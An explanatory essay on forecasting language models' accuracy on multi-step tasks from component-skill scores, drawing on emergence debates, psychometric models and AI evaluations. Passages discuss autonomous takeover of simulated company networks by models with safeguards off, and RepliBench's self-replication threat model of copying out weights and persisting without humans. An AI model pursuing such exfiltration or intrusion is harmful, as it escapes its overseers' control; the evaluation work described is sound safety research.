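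At each pass through the training data, the team generated 50 images and used three classifiers to judge shape, colour and size. A model's accuracy was the product of the probabilities that the classifiers assigned to the requested properties. Shape and size were roughly right by the fourth pass, but the images were still mostly red up to the tenth. At around the 20th pass, the model began to use blue correctly in new combinations that differed from a training image in one property. It generated the small blue triangle correctly only at around the 40th pass, when its accuracy on that combination rose abruptly. Progress looked smooth when the scores for the three properties were added instead of multiplied.

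The experiment defined the composite score as a product, so it couldn't test whether the product rule predicts composite accuracy. It does show that the composite score stayed low until the model learned the slowest component. But a standalone test of colour would have given a misleading forecast. The model first learned the combinations in its training images, which included large blue circles, so it could draw a blue shape well before it could draw a small blue triangle.

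Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of how such jumps arise. Suppose a task needs n abilities, and a system learns each one with probability p in any unit of training time, independently of the others, and never forgets it. The chance that it has learned all n by time t is

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p at 5%, the chance of having learned any one ability is 64% after 20 units of time, 87% after 40 and 95% after 60. The chance of having learned all ten abilities in a set of ten is 1%, 25% and 62% at the same times. Larger sets take longer to learn, but learning time grows more slowly than the size of the set. The chance of having learned the whole set passes one half after 14 units for one ability, 53 for ten and 97 for a hundred.

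### Jumps that come from the scoring

In the same year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They start from the observation that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. If the chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is

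e^(−L × loss).

Suppose the loss falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over four models of increasing size. Accuracy per token then rises from 37% to 61%, 78% and 88%. Accuracy on ten-token answers goes from 0.005% to 0.7%, 8% and 29%.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether an ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. Models from the GPT-3 family multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only an exactly correct answer counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When the same outputs were rescored by the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly with model size. A larger test also showed that the small models sometimes got the exact answer, which a short test could easily miss.

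They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the sudden abilities that other researchers had reported there appeared under one of two scores. One requires the answer to match the reference exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. For Google's LaMDA models, they replaced the multiple-choice score with one that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose in image networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

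Users often need the whole task done, so the sudden gain is real for them even if a smoother score improves gradually. The smoother score is still useful to forecasters because it can show progress while the all-or-nothing score is zero.

### Forecasting from partial credit

An evaluator may be able to forecast a composite ability before it appears. They would score the steps inside composite runs, track step accuracy from one model to the next, and extend the trend to later models. Multiplying the predicted step accuracies then gives an estimate of accuracy on the whole task.

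The second model in the table gets 90% of steps right and completes 0.5% of fifty-step tasks. A hundred runs would probably produce at most one success, which is little help in predicting how the next model will do. But each run lasts about ten steps on average, counting the one that fails, so the same runs include about 1,000 attempted steps, enough to estimate the error rate per step to within about two percentage points. If the error rate keeps halving with each model, the fifth model will complete 53% of the tasks. If it falls by only a third each time, the fifth model will complete 22%. Uncertainty about the trend therefore affects the forecast more than measurement error does.

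Nearly all of those 1,000 attempts are at early steps, since fewer than 2% of the runs get to step 40. If the task has a difficult step near the end, the evaluator won't see it. Suppose the fifth model gets each of the first 49 steps right 98.75% of the time but the last one only 5% of the time. It would complete 2.7% of tasks instead of 53%. If the evaluator can construct a correct intermediate point, starting some runs from there would reveal such a step.

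Interference also makes the forecast less reliable, because step accuracy measured in short composites may fall in longer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug in *CodeWalk* when each appeared alone, but it completed fewer tasks with three bugs than with two.

The method is least reliable when a model learns the composition step separately. In the Skill-Mix experiments by Zhao and colleagues, LLaMA-2's ability to combine three skills improved only modestly after training on single skills but greatly after training on combinations. A forecaster who tracked its single-skill score would have expected the reverse. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test of cybersecurity abilities, is based on a similar observation that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or deal with their own errors.

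Sometimes accuracy on the composite task never jumps. When Okawa and colleagues trained a model on a different set of four combinations, in which small shapes were tied more closely to other properties, it drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on extra combinations did not fix this.

### Different causes, same curve

You can't tell how many steps a task has from the shape of its composite accuracy curve. If a ten-step task starts with an error rate of 20% per step, and that rate halves with each new model, four models in a row score 11%, 35%, 60% and 78%. A twenty-step task that starts at 10% per step, with the same halving, gives almost the same scores: 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%.

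Mechanisms that involve no multiplication can produce a similar curve. On a multiple-choice question, the score switches from zero to one when the correct option becomes the most probable, even if its probability has been rising slowly. If many questions switch at about the same time, the average score jumps. A time limit can have the same effect. If a job takes an agent 11 hours and the limit is 10, a modest gain in speed turns failure into success. A model may also have acquired one missing ability, or learned to combine abilities it already had. A sudden gain is therefore weak evidence for the product rule unless someone has also measured accuracy on the individual steps.

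### A simulated network that two models solved at once

A recent case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures whether a model can take one over without help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

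The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and no security team was defending the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The results therefore don't reliably show what the public versions could do against a defended company.

Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route, so it comes with no list of steps for giving partial credit. The main published results are for whole runs. A speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* says that yes-or-no results in simpler hacking exercises are easy to grade but make progress hard to measure.

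An earlier and easier range, The Last Ones, does have step counts. It is a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the chain. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs.

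Those averages allow a rough test of forecasting from partial credit. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and each run stops at the first step the model can't get past. An average of 16 steps then means a 95% chance of passing each step, and about a 22% chance of finishing. Ten runs by such a model would include no successes about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6's record is a little worse than the forecast but could be bad luck. For Mythos Preview, an average of 22 steps implies a 46% chance of finishing, compared with the observed 30%, which is well within chance. The step counts for Opus 4.6 thus gave a useful warning that a full success might be close. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished 6 of 10 runs, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

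But the steps are probably not equally hard. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that these progress curves can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

The product rule gives a rough estimate of how much the steps in Zero Energy would have had to improve. The logarithm of composite accuracy is the number of steps times the logarithm of step accuracy, so the ratio of two models' logarithms doesn't depend on the number of steps. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had a 10% chance of solving the range and GPT-6.2 Astra had a 78% chance, about the lowest figure easily compatible with 12 successes in 12 runs. The error rate per step would have had to fall roughly ninefold. If Astra's true chance was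 95%, it would have had to fall about 45-fold. Going from almost no successes to almost no failures therefore takes a large improvement in the steps, even though multiplication can make steady progress look sudden.

That makes other explanations more plausible, at least as partial ones. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. If Zero Energy required such research, GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked a necessary component skill. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even the two successful models differed widely in speed, with median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin. The comparison also mixes two OpenAI product lines, of which Sol is the cheaper.

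AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer than it did. Earlier in the year, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the trend AISI fitted to time horizons on shorter cyber tasks, though AISI describes that curve as neither a prediction nor a law.

A record of where GPT-5.6 Sol's runs stopped would help distinguish the explanations. Failures scattered across the steps would fit a steady error rate per step, while repeated failures at the same obstacle would suggest a missing ability. If the model was still making progress when its budget ran out, the budget limit may have produced much of the jump.

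## How well untested combinations can be forecast

Evaluators use tests of component skills to forecast both failure and success on a composite task. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy range because it lacked one necessary skill, a test of that skill alone could have forecast the failure. Component tests could not have forecast the later models' success with the same confidence, because a model can have every skill and still fail to combine them.

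These arguments matter most when nobody wants to run the whole task. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers the skills a model would need to copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. These skills are obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), setting up on another computer and staying there.

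### From a missing component to failure

Suppose a model almost never manages to copy its weights out of a secured server. An evaluator who concludes that it can't replicate itself relies on four premises:

1. Every way of replicating includes this component.
2. The model succeeds at the component in at most a small share p of test attempts.
3. It would do no better at the component in the real task.
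4. It gets one attempt and no outside help.

If all four hold, the probability that the model replicates itself is at most p, because a series task can't succeed more often than its least reliable part. The evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the other components to set this limit.

The model may have another route to the goal. If r is its chance of completing the task when the component fails, the limit becomes

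P(whole) ≤ p + (1 − p) × r.

If p is 2% and r is 10%, the limit rises from 2% to about 12%. It is often hard to be sure that r is zero. Nobody could list the skills that every successful attack would need for Zero Energy, for example.

Retries and tools also weaken the argument. A model that succeeds at a component 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts, which helps if it can detect success and its failures do no lasting harm. Tools can supply the component instead. The office assistant may convert units badly by itself but could call a conversion function, and a person who already has a copy of the weights could give them to the model.

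Finally, the test may have understated the model's ability. No successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%. More time or a better prompt could raise that rate, and a low score can reflect low effort as well as inability. The conclusion also applies to only one version of the model.

### From competent components to success

The argument in the other direction needs these premises:

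1. The list of components is complete and includes the work of connecting their results.
2. The model is about as accurate on each component inside the whole task as it is alone.
3. The accuracies are high enough for their product to be high too.

No bound based on standalone scores supports this argument. A model could score 100% on every component alone and still fail the composite every time. The separately learned skills in *When Skills Fail to Compose* came close to this. Interference can also be milder, as in GPT-5.6 Sol's bug repairs. Leaving out a component can harm a forecast as much as interference can, as omitting diagnosis did in the Halden forecasts.

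The consequences of a wrong forecast depend on its purpose. When an evaluator wants to know whether a model is dangerous, wrongly inferring that it will fail a composite task because it lacks a component skill gives false reassurance, while wrongly inferring that it will succeed because it has all the component skills gives a false alarm. For a firm deciding whether to rely on a model as an office assistant, the second mistake is usually more expensive.

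### Models in which skills multiply

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, face the same problem with students. In 1980 Susan Embretson, then publishing as Whitely, proposed a multicomponent model for questions that take several mental steps. Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, give the chance of getting every component right as

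P(all components right) = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_K

P_k = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_k − b_k)),

where θ_k is a person's ability on component k and b_k is how hard that component is in the question at hand. Each P_k is the chance of success given that the preceding component went right, so this is the chain rule with a formula for each term. The abilities are latent, which means that researchers infer them from the pattern of answers.

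Whitely applied the model to verbal analogies. People first answered whole analogies. Later they did two separate tasks made from the same questions: stating the rule behind the analogy, and choosing the answer when given the correct rule. With results for the parts and the whole, two more quantities can be estimated:

P(whole right) = a × P(all components right) + g × P(some component wrong).

Here a is the chance of getting a composite right when every component is right, which is one minus the compositionality gap. The chance of getting it right despite a failed component is g, which covers guesses and shortcuts. In the earlier hypothetical test where a model solved 45 of 100 composites, a was 40/64, or 62.5%, and g was 5/36, or 14%. If the model gets both components right on only half of a new set of composites, and a and g stay the same, it should solve about 38% of the set.

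The DINA model treats each skill as something a student either has or lacks. (The name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate".) A table lists the skills each question requires, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 − s, if the student has every required skill

g, if the student lacks at least one,

where s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of a lucky or unexplained success. de la Torre (2009), in *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation*, fitted the model to middle-school students' answers on subtracting fractions. The question 7 3/5 − 4/5 requires three skills: subtracting simple fractions, separating the whole number from the fraction, and borrowing from the whole number. Students with all three answered correctly 87% of the time.

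De la Torre points out that g also reflects students who solve a question by a method missing from the table. When g is high, lacking a component skill is therefore weak evidence that a student will fail the question. The model is also crude, because it gives a student who lacks one required skill the same chance of answering correctly as a student who lacks all of them.

Bijl (2024), in *Tracking Student Skills Real-Time Through a Continuous-Variable Dynamic Bayesian Network*, objects that an estimate such as "60% chance of mastery" doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Bijl instead gives each success rate a probability distribution, which narrows as results come in. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, two correct answers out of three and 29 out of 48 both give an estimate of 60%. But the forecasts differ for a task that uses the skill five times and requires it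 to succeed every time. Averaging the chance of five successes over the possible success rates gives 17% after the short test and 9% after the long one, while using the 60% estimate alone gives 0.6⁵, or 8%, for both. The forecast is higher after the short test because the true rate could still easily be 80% or more, and those high rates account for most of the expected successes.

### Models in which strengths offset weaknesses

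Other psychometric models add abilities together before turning them into a probability. With two abilities, the formula is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α_1 θ_1 + α_2 θ_2 + β)),

where α_1 and α_2 are the weights of the two abilities in that question and β sets how easy it is. Psychometricians call this a compensatory model, because a high θ_1 can make up for a low θ_2. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, argue that multiplication suits a problem such as solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which takes skill with both fractions and equations. Adding suits problems that a student can solve with either of two skills.

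The two models can give very different forecasts for a system with uneven skills, even when they agree about an average one. Suppose a task requires writing formulas and converting units, and both models give a system with abilities of 0 and 0 a 25% chance of success. Compare a balanced system, with abilities of 1 and 1, to an uneven one, with 3 for formulas and −1 for conversion. With equal weights, the adding model gives both systems 71%, since their abilities have the same sum. The multiplying model gives the balanced system 53% and the uneven one 26%.

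Tamano and colleagues examined what happens when an analyst fits the adding model to results that come from multiplication. Earlier studies had found that the average errors were small, especially when people good at one skill tended to be good at the other. But the adding model underestimates people who are much better at one skill than the other, particularly on their stronger skill. They fail questions that the model predicts they would pass given their total ability, so fitting the model lowers the estimate of that skill. The model also slightly overestimates people who are near average on both skills. A good average fit is therefore not enough to decide which formula to trust for a language model with uneven abilities.

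Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted both kinds of formula to the results of language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. The models answered directly, with chain of thought, or as agents that kept notes in files. The fitted formula correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out results when it multiplied two abilities, and 84.7% when it added two abilities or used only one.

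Huang and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that strength in one planning ability can't fully offset weakness in the other. Their adding formula gives both abilities the same weight in every problem, so only the sum of the abilities matters and the formula is equivalent to one with a single ability. The results do support using two abilities rather than one. A fair test of multiplying the abilities would let the weights in the adding formula differ between problems, as Tamano and colleagues do.

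### Rating what a task demands

Forecasting accuracy on a new task requires an estimate of the task's difficulty as well as a fitted ability. Embretson and Yang describe an extension of the multicomponent model that estimates difficulty from features of the question. For reading comprehension, the difficulty of taking in the text depends on its vocabulary and grammar, while the difficulty of choosing an answer depends on how much inference the question requires.

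*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to AI, called ADeLe. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. One scale measures the amount of work. Ten simple additions that must all be right demand no more mathematical skill than one, but they leave more room for error.

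The team rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a predictor to estimate the chance of success from the ratings and how easy the answer was to guess. They measured how often the predictor gave a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where chance is 50%. The average across models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, was 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for new tasks and 75% for new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 69% on new benchmarks.

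The forecast probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, differing by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. So the method forecast success rates better than it predicted which questions a model would fail. Most questions were short exercises, and the study didn't build composites from components the models had already passed, so it doesn't establish how well the ratings capture interference.

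For comparison, in *Look Before you Leap* (2025), a language model that could search the literature predicted test scores from written descriptions of the tests, with an average error of 14 points. A method that requires component tests should have a smaller error to justify the extra testing, although the mix of scores in that study makes an exact comparison impossible.

### Predicting agents from their subtasks

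In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of forecasting from components. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2.

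The team first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation added errors drawn from the model's record to the real heights, picked the two blocks with the largest estimated heights, and recorded the true height of the tower they would make. The average of these tower heights forecasts how the model would do if it estimated heights as accurately in the full task as in the subtask.

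The simulation improves on multiplication because it doesn't have to count each measurement as right or wrong. A small error has no effect unless it changes which blocks look tallest. The team compared the forecast with the actual result using the ratio

(actual − random) / (forecast − random),

where "random" is the result of picking blocks at random. With heights spread evenly between 5 and 10 centimetres, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the forecast were 17.2 centimetres and the model's towers averaged 16.1, the ratio would be 0.5.

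Most models did worse than their forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Prompt length didn't explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the forecast level.

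The forecasts worked better for a task in which the model was given the heights and had to build two towers as equal in height as possible. The software replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed about as well as their subtask results implied. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the only task, but did no better than the other models on the full task.

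Everitt and colleagues interpret the ratio as a measure of goal-directedness, or how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal. A low ratio could also come from a model failing to work out how the subtasks fit together, but judging by the team's logs, this seems to have been rare. In three of the four main tasks, the team had to hint in the prompt that a model's first arrangement might not be the best. The team also excluded runs that didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, which may have made some models look closer to their forecasts. All the tasks used toy blocks, and the team left out reasoning models because they often made up the software's replies.

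### Joined programs that miss the baseline in both directions

In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) joined existing programming problems so that the output of one program became the input of the next. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller QwQ-32B. The table covers three kinds of task: predicting what the programs output, filling in missing blocks of code, and translating programs from Python to C. Each pair of figures is the product baseline followed by the observed score, in per cent.

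| Task and model | One program | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting output, DeepSeek-R1 | 94.1 | 88.6 / 79.1 | 83.4 / 79.3 |
| Predicting output, QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 68.3 / 74.5 | 56.4 / 72.4 |
| Filling in code, DeepSeek-R1 | 69.5 | 48.3 / 17.4 | 33.5 / 16.2 |
| Filling in code, QwQ-32B | 48.9 | 23.9 / 12.9 | 11.7 / 9.4 |
| Python to C, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 67.9 / 86.0 | 55.9 / 85.2 |
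| Python to C, QwQ-32B | 65.6 | 43.0 / 60.2 | 28.2 / 46.0 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the baseline is 31 points too high on pairs of fill-in problems and 29 points too low on three translated programs. Part of the shortfall on fill-in problems may come from an unlisted component skill, formatting answers in JSON. The model was told to return the missing code as plain text for a single program, but to return all the pieces in JSON for joined programs. That would help explain why accuracy fell sharply from one program to two and then barely changed with a third.

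The high translation scores are harder to explain. DeepSeek-R1 did better on pairs than on single programs, so the joined programs may have been easier than average. The joining method could have caused this, because it uses only programs whose inputs and outputs fit together. Some translation errors may also have left the final output unchanged.

Fang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its answer was right, using single programs for training and joined ones for testing. It was 83% accurate on DeepSeek-R1's pairs of fill-in problems, but the model failed 83% of those pairs, so labelling every attempt a failure would have done as well. For QwQ-32B, the classifier was 74% accurate, compared with 87% for labelling every attempt a failure. The method also requires the finished reasoning, so at best it could catch a bad answer before someone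 uses it.

### Forecasting the kind of failure

A forecast of the failure rate doesn't show an operator what the failures will look like. An analyst using THERP tries to list possible errors in advance, and reading the instructions sometimes reveals a conflict. For instance, someone who knew the MIT licence could have foreseen that it would conflict with the limit on line length. Such forecasts require studying the task, because component scores don't show which requirements conflict.

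Patterns of failure don't always carry over from one kind of task to another. In the digit tasks of *When Skills Fail to Compose*, 8.5 to 12.0% of wrong outputs matched the result of applying only the second skill, at most 4.6% matched the result of applying only the first, and most matched neither. For the record-editing tasks, the team had recorded a prediction that the earlier edit would be lost, but it was present in 60 to 72% of outputs, while the later edit was present in only 10 to 30%.

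Everitt and colleagues found a more stable pattern, in which models took too few measurements in each larger task that included measuring. A forecaster who had seen this in one block task could reasonably have predicted it in the next. The forecaster would have needed to see a composite task, though, because the same models measured more carefully when given the measuring subtask alone.

Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities gives a different sort of explanation. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system is forecast to fail because its second ability is below the level the task demands. This could help an operator decide where to add help or checking, but it doesn't show whether the system will refuse, stop early or give a plausible wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues tested how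 well their ratings predict success, which is easier than showing that a shortfall in one ability caused a particular failure.

*Playing Psychic* reports two common problems, found by inspecting failed fill-in attempts after the runs. The models lost track of values passed between programs, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. To test whether the kind of failure can be forecast, a forecaster would have to assign probabilities to such categories before the runs and do better than someone who always names the most common one.

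### New combinations, longer ones and new models

A method that works for new combinations of the same size may fail on combinations with more components or on a different model. The table lists the data each method needs.

| Method | New combination | More components | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Standalone scores | Standalone scores | The new model's standalone scores |
| Simulation from subtasks | Subtask errors and a program that works out their effect | The same | The new model's subtask errors |
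| Curve fitted to composites | Results on other composites of that size | Results on composites nearly as long | The new model's results on composites |
| Multicomponent model | Component scores, with a and g from similar composites | Evidence that a and g stay the same | The new model's component scores, and evidence that a and g carry over |
| Demand ratings | Ratings of the new task | Ratings that include the amount of work | The new model's results on rated tasks |

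Untested combinations are usually easiest to forecast when they have the same number of skills as combinations already tested. In the tests with several instructions, forecasts for such combinations were much more accurate with composite data than with only standalone scores.

Forecasting accuracy with more components than were tested is riskier. Assuming that a third fill-in program would lower DeepSeek-R1's score by the same proportion as the second did, the forecast would be 4%, but the model scored 16%. For QwQ-32B's translations from Python to C, the same method gives 55%, but the model scored 46%.

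A new model may not improve equally on every component skill. Huang and colleagues found that larger models and chain of thought improved the ability to judge which actions are possible and what they lead to, but barely changed the ability to work out which goals are reachable and what every route to them must include. A forecaster who expected a larger model to gain equally on both abilities would overestimate its success on problems that require both. Extending trends in partial credit to a model that doesn't exist yet carries a similar risk.

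Training can also change how component accuracy relates to composite accuracy, as it did for one model trained on joined mathematics problems. Stronger models may also be harder to predict. On new benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues' predictor ranked a success above a failure 83% of the time for GPT-4o but only 71% of the time for the more accurate o1. They think this is partly because their collection had too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.
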